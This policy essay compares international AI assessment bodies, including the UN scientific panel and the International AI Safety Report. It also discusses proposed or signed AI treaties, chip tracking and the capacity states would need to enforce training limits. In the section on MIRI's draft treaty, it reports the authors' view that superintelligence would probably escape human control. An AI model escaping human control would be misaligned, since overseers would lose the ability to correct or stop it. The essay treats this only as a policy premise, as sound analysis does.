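In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson found that many of the environmental assessments they examined had little visible effect. An assessment was more likely to influence people who considered it relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and considered their concerns. Haas's expert networks need credibility most, but on this account even excellent experts may fail to persuade a government that had no part in their work.

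In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American think tank, ranked India among the five largest sources of greenhouse gases. Two Indian researchers, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, objected that the ranking treated methane from poor farmers' rice fields like carbon dioxide from American cars. Their complaint was largely about who had decided how to count emissions, so more accurate measurements would not have settled it.

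The three qualities can also conflict. Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treated the Panel's design as a balance between rigour and legitimacy. A small group of specialists in frontier AI could write a more rigorous report, but many governments would ask who had chosen them.

**Relevance** depends on the reader. The International AI Safety Report is most useful to a country with frontier developers or an AI institute. The UN Panel's report also covers farming, schools and languages, which concern far more governments, but it presents its findings on seven subjects in fewer than 20 pages. Governments also want different things from the report. In June, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether it would contain concrete recommendations, while India wanted no policy prescriptions and as much attention to benefits as to risks.

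Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations, because these would quickly politicise it. The United Nations University (2025) likewise argues that separating assessment from regulation preserves scientific credibility. But governments with few officials, which most wanted recommendations, then have to work out the policy themselves.

Scientific advisory bodies need time to build credibility, and the Panel had little. Ressa said that the members had roughly a month to argue over the report's contents, and the Panel is only now due to consult outside experts. The report shows signs of haste. Its summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the main text gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. By contrast, the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew over 78,000 review comments. Even that kind of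 review can miss errors, as when the IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

The co-chairs have also made stronger claims in public than the report does. Ressa said in the press release that the risks "to our species" were too high. The Panel promises in the report to avoid undue optimism or pessimism, but governments that already suspect it of bias may judge it by her remarks.

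The UN Panel's clearest advantage over the International AI Safety Report is legitimacy, because every member state could take part in creating the Panel. The Report depends more on its British sponsor and on the countries that nominate advisers.

There is little evidence so far that either body has changed a government's policy. The first full International AI Safety Report came out just before the Paris summit, but leaders there still dropped the risk thresholds they had promised in Seoul. The report has more clearly influenced researchers, who built on it when writing the first Singapore Consensus in 2025.

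### Should governments approve the text?

The IPCC gets governments to commit to its findings by having them approve each summary line by line. Scientists must confirm that any change is consistent with the full report. Once a government has approved a summary, it cannot easily dismiss the science as somebody else's opinion.

This has a drawback. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, any sentence in the summary that made one government uncomfortable was at risk. Governments removed figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had deleted almost 75% of the text in his part of the summary.

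Approving a scientific summary does not always bind governments. In October 2018, they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

The findings of the UN's AI Panel are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. This saves time and stops governments from weakening uncomfortable findings, but it also lets a government ignore the report without contradicting anything it has signed. Some pressure to soften the text remains. Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

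It seems better for AI assessments to avoid line-by-line approval. The IPCC's last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and an AI assessment that took half as long would describe systems no longer in use.

### The American objection

The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to AP (2026). She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The same administration had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

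Governments cede no authority to the Panel, which can neither set rules nor recommend them. But the worry that its work will lead to a larger UN role has some basis. The preliminary report assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks with developers. At the launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A government that opposes global rules could reasonably see this as more than neutral science.

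Ukraine shares the American concern about authoritarian influence. It abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). But the Panel has two American and two Chinese members, and its report does not read as if Beijing or Moscow had controlled it. The report warns about mass surveillance and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models described governments more favourably where the state had tighter control of the media.

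The complaint about transparency is partly right. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN published an open call with criteria and that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The resolution does not require him to say why he preferred one candidate to another. Britain, which supported the Panel, asked it in February to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. In June the British delegate was still asking whether the Panel would publish its methods.

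Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine that the United States had also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, after backing the first. The report is produced outside the UN, so objections to the UN cannot fully explain the American position. Both bodies can work without American support, but most of the unpublished data they lack belongs to American companies.

### Can annual reports keep up?

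Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel, which reports every year, "considerably agile". But the EU's delegate told the co-chairs that AI changes too fast for an annual cycle, and asked for rapid assessments between reports.

The Panel's own figures support the EU. It cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make them about ten times longer. Some of the evidence was already old when the Panel published it. The Panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but do less well on eight-hour ones, and warns that systems have improved since the study.

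Findings about which countries have the computing power, who designs the safety tests and which languages developers neglect go out of date more slowly than test scores. An annual report suits these subjects, while an AI institute is better placed to tell a minister what last month's model can do. Briefs and updates can cover some recent developments, but they still depend on published research.

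### Can a shared assessment stand in for national expertise?

A shared assessment can replace some of the reading that national experts would otherwise do, but not their testing or their judgement. This is a great help to a small state, because the preliminary report cites nearly 400 sources, more than a ministry with two or three technology officials could get through. Officials can also use the report to check what companies say when selling their products. Morocco's delegate said in June that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies that create it, and Uganda's said that developing countries lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems.

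Suppose Eritrea's health ministry is considering an AI translation tool for its clinics. The Panel reports that machine translation in Tigrinya, which many Eritreans speak, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The ministry now knows that it should test such a tool before trusting it. But to find out whether the product on offer makes these mistakes, it needs nurses and translators who can check the output.

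The Panel cannot test unreleased frontier systems. Its mandate is to review existing research, so it would have no reason to test a model even if a developer offered one. A government that wants to know about these systems before their release needs its own evaluators or an ally who will share results. The Panel also excludes military AI, so it cannot help a defence ministry decide whether a neighbouring country's new system is a threat.

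Scientists also cannot decide what is in a country's interest. The Panel explains that local developers can adapt models with downloadable weights, that no foreign company can cut off access to them, and that anyone can remove the models' safeguards. Countries can use this evidence correctly and still reach different conclusions. One that fears losing access to American models might welcome models with downloadable weights, while one that fears terrorism might want limits on them.

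Governments need some expertise even to apply findings that seem straightforward. The Panel reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish studies found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A finance minister in Kenya needs an economist who can judge whether Kenya's labour market is more like America's or Denmark's, if either.

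When European governments negotiated limits on sulphur pollution in the early 1990s, they used a shared computer model called RAINS, which estimated where each country's emissions landed and what it would cost to cut them. Governments supplied national figures for the model. The shared assessment worked because countries had their own experts, who could check how the model used those figures.

The UN Panel needs such experts too. It acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries, and in June Indonesia offered to help it find research from elsewhere. If poorer countries have no researchers to do this work, their governments will keep receiving reports about other countries' economies.

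## What do AI treaties require, and could states carry them out?

No AI treaty signed so far limits how powerful an AI system a developer may build. Proposed treaties with such limits would require states to track chips, inspect data centres and stop training runs, which few governments could do today.

### The Council of Europe convention

Governments began signing the Framework Convention on AI in Vilnius in September 2024. The text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its most demanding duties require each party to:

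- adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, including tests before first use where appropriate
- give people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, and a way to complain to an authority
- consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium
- set up independent oversight with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources"
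- report on its progress to the other parties within two years, and regularly after that.

The convention requires its members to have national capacity, but states can join without it. It doesn't define how much expertise is enough, and it has no inspectors to check whether members have it.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must address the risks from private companies, but they can do so either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

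Even where the convention exempts research, parties must exchange useful information about AI's significant effects, including risks that have arisen in research. The convention also encourages them to involve states that have not joined. A government that learned of a dangerous unreleased model would therefore have some duty to tell the other parties, but the duty applies only "as appropriate", which gives the government wide discretion to say nothing.

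The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify, including at least three of its member states. The convention therefore needs at least four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not one. It would take effect three to four months after the last of these.

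A lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the delay, since the UK, Japan and Canada all have AI institutes and have not ratified. The EU had an easier decision because its AI Act already did most of what the convention requires, and it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through that Act. Downs and colleagues judge a treaty's depth by how far it changes what states do. By that standard, the convention is shallow for the EU but could be deeper for a signatory with no AI law, such as one that would have to create an oversight body.

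### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its purposes. Chinese officials said in 2025 that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

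*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists 12 founders in Asia and 10 in Africa. The others include Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia in Europe. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the EU's members did not sign that month. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa also signed, so the signatories are not all adversaries of the West.

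By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and that month China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation is not yet fully operational. China says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South.

"Capacity" could mean two things here. The organisation could teach officials to evaluate AI systems, which would help them check claims by any supplier, including Chinese ones. Or it could provide Chinese systems and teach people to use them. Clinics and schools might benefit from that sooner, but their governments would still have to rely on the supplier's account of how the systems behave. None of the purposes China has described requires a member to be able to test AI or restrain a developer.

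### Washington's supply-chain partnerships

The United States has organised its partners around supply chains. Its Pax Silica initiative began in December 2025 with a declaration on securing supplies of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel were among the first members, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration is a political commitment, so legislatures did not have to ratify it and it creates no duties under international law. The statement on AI-led growth from the Washington summit in June 2026 was also a declaration of shared aims.

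This doesn't necessarily make Pax Silica weaker than the Shanghai agreement. A member that falls out with Washington could lose access to chips, while a member of the Shanghai organisation that ignores its broadly worded purpose may lose nothing. Members also need to contribute different things. Export controls and secure supply chains depend more on customs officers and trade lawyers than on people who can test a model, so a government can be a useful supply-chain partner while knowing very little about what frontier AI can do.

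### Belfield's steps towards an international agency

In September 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, set out a much more ambitious plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would first regulate their own developers. An International AI Agency would then align and monitor these national systems. Finally, a Secure Chips Agreement would restrict advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had certified.

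The table follows this order. Its last two columns are inferences from what each step involves.

| Step | What a government must be able to do at home | Part of national capacity it tests most |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and risk assessment before large training runs | Make developers report their plans, and judge whether a run is safe enough | Authority, technical evaluation |
| Stronger security | Tell whether a developer could keep out criminals and foreign spies | Technical evaluation |
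| Usage reports and data-centre audits | Find the large data centres and check what their chips are doing | Ability to carry out |
| Approval before release | Test a model and, if necessary, block it | Technical evaluation, authority |
| Joint evaluations through a network of institutes | Provide testers whose results other countries trust | Technical evaluation |
| Agreed safeguards, monitoring and trial inspections | Accept outside scrutiny of its own regulator and admit inspectors | Strategic understanding, authority |
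| Chip registry, followed by random audits | Record every advanced chip and follow it from one owner to the next | Ability to carry out |

Some of these checks could be done without revealing much about a developer's work. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

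The plan assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power, so that regulators need to watch only five to ten companies. It also relies on a concentrated supply chain. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each controlled good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier AI with fewer chips or across scattered sites.

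Belfield expected the first institutions to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. Two years later, the record is mixed. AI institutes have run joint tests, and the EU now requires notice of large training runs. But the United States abandoned its proposed reporting rule after a change of president, and the summits meant to develop international safeguards dropped their promised thresholds. A plan made of successive steps also has to allow for governments losing capacity they have begun to build.

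### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by working backwards from the outcome they wanted to prevent. The agreement would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so.

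The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The EU presumes a systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the ban would begin. Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. Negotiators could move both of the draft's thresholds, since nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

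No one would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A hidden cluster of that size is therefore of limited use unless training methods improve.

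Because algorithms improve, the draft would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. An executive council, starting with the United States and China, would run the agreement. The coalition would use sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, measures to disrupt prohibited projects.

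Governments would reach the full agreement in stages, and each stage would require more of a signatory:

| Stage | What a signatory must be able to do at home | Where it would probably struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Know where its large data centres are and what unreleased systems can do | Technical evaluation, because most of this knowledge comes from developers |
| Trials of verification | Admit foreign specialists to some sites without exposing other secrets | Authority over private and military sites |
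| Formal agreement: chips | Find existing chips, move them to monitored sites and trace new ones | Ability to carry out |
| Formal agreement: training | Approve medium-sized runs and stop large ones | Technical evaluation, authority |
| Formal agreement: research | Define forbidden research and enforce the ban fairly | All four parts |

The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, risk leaks and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that nothing less would work, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. This argument matters most to readers who share their view that superintelligence would probably escape human control. Governments that think this unlikely would give up a great deal to guard against other risks,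 which they might be able to reduce with smaller sacrifices.

### Where most states would fail

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have few large training runs to approve or stop, and Belfield's domestic rules would hardly affect them. MIRI's limit on small clusters would affect them more, because universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies in many countries can afford more than 16 advanced chips. A cluster of that size fits into two servers and draws about 20 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, so electricity records would not reveal it. Sales records could reveal new chips, but smuggled ones might leave no records. A low threshold would therefore extend a duty from a handful of governments to nearly all of them, and many would probably be unable to carry it out.

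Countries with developers would struggle more with testing models and controlling their release, both of which Qiao and colleagues assessed as weak points. Of the two countries that matter most, the United States has specialists at CAISI, but they have no power to stop a release, and in China it is unclear who would judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

Restrictions on research would be the hardest to carry out. Suppose a university finds a cheaper way to train models that design proteins, and the same method also works for general-purpose AI. Banning the method could delay new medicines, but allowing it could weaken the limits on training. To decide, an official would have to understand the method technically and judge how much danger the country is prepared to accept. Few governments have people who could judge such cases every week, and those people would often have to come from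 the laboratories whose work they were restricting.

### Could a treaty supply the missing capacity?

Shared inspectors could supply some of the technical skill. A small state would not need its own experts on chip monitoring if an agency sent a team it trusted. The state would still need to know where its chips were, give the team a legal right to enter, and act on what the team found. Inspectors also cannot make up for a government's lack of authority over its own army or largest companies.

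A fund could pay for customs systems, registries and staff, as the ozone fund paid for national offices. The Council of Europe convention encourages parties to help states that have not joined, but creates no such fund. The Shanghai organisation's main purpose is capacity-building, but it has not yet begun work. A fund attached to a treaty on training limits could spend fairly little on each country, because most would need inspectors and record-keepers rather than a full AI institute. The main difficulty would be keeping technical staff when developers could pay them much more.

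Treaties can also give weaker states more time to comply, as the ozone treaty did. With AI, however, a state that had ten years to build a chip registry could become the obvious place to hide a cluster. A safer treaty would phase in duties by risk, requiring states to record large data centres immediately and small clusters later, and would let an international team do this work for states that can't yet do it themselves.

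Belfield also proposes allowing only certified countries to import advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to build capacity. But a poor country might need specialists to pass certification and chips to attract those specialists. The scheme would also need chip-exporting countries to apply the same rules for many years, whereas the US diffusion framework, which rationed chips by country, lasted about four months. Certification would be fairer if the agency helped applicants meet its requirements and gave them temporary access to computing power in the meantime.

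### Agree now, or have a draft ready?

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may later want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. He is also one of the four authors of the MIRI draft, so the two papers are not independent support for the same regime. *The Closing Window* makes a more modest claim, however, which a government can accept without wanting a ban today. It identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and classifies them by how easily governments could reverse them:

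| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training; the creation of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
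| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitors; the political influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak enforcement |

Barnett based this classification on judgement rather than measurement, but the reasoning behind the first row is persuasive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could delete a dangerous model but be unable to prove that no copies remained.

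Improvements in algorithms have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after somewhere between 14 months and just over four years. The cluster of 16 chips that now needs two years to reach MIRI's upper limit could then train an equally capable model in a week.

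The argument is a serious objection to the view that governments should wait for a crisis. A crisis can create political will, but if it begins with the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy, monitoring the chips that train models will no longer be enough. Governments would also have to monitor the chips that run them, which is a far larger task.

The case for waiting is that an early agreement could be a bad one. Leicht warns that governments' views of AI may change during the talks. A threshold fixed now may soon be too high to prevent danger or so low that it prohibits useful work. Verification methods also need more testing. A treaty that failed publicly could make the next attempt harder.

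Both sides want to prepare in advance. Leicht wants governments to have narrow proposals ready for a crisis, and the MIRI researchers want measures ready for when leaders decide to act. But a draft agreement keeps restraint possible only if governments can still carry it out. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example, could be worthwhile but would not help anyone find chips.

The best early measures are therefore those that would be useful under many possible treaties and harder to carry out later. Governments could record new chips at the factory, require notice of large data centres and test monitoring devices without agreeing on whether superintelligence is near. Barnett considers tracking new chips considerably easier than finding those already sold. These steps would not stop anyone from developing better algorithms or dangerous models, so they address only part of his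 argument. A government that believes such models are close has a stronger reason to seek actual limits now.

### What rival blocs do to shared information

Membership of these groups overlaps. The United States, the UK, Japan and Israel have signed the Council of Europe convention and take part in Pax Silica. Georgia has signed both the convention and the Shanghai agreement. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe and helped found the Shanghai organisation, but it has not signed the convention.

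A country that belongs to both groups could pass on warnings that would otherwise stay within one, but its dual membership could also make others more cautious about sharing information with it. If the convention were in force and Georgia had ratified it, the UK might hesitate to send Georgia details of an unrepaired weakness in an AI system, for fear that they would reach Shanghai. Because of this disclosure dilemma, parties would probably share only what they were willing to let every group see.

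Separate technical guidelines could lead to conflicting safety reports. The international network of AI institutes is already writing guidance on evaluation, and the Shanghai organisation was meant to draft its own guidelines. If the two use different tests, a health ministry in Tanzania could receive one report that a model is safe and another that it is not, and be unable to tell why they disagree. Members that joined a group to secure chips or models may also be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass their supplier.

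Any limit on training would be hardest to enforce if the chip supply chain were divided. Barnett expects geopolitical changes to make both existing chips and new production harder to track. Tracking is practical today because few factories make advanced chips. The more American export controls push China to build its own chip industry, the less either side can learn from records it controls, and the more a future treaty would depend on each side letting the other's inspectors into its factories.
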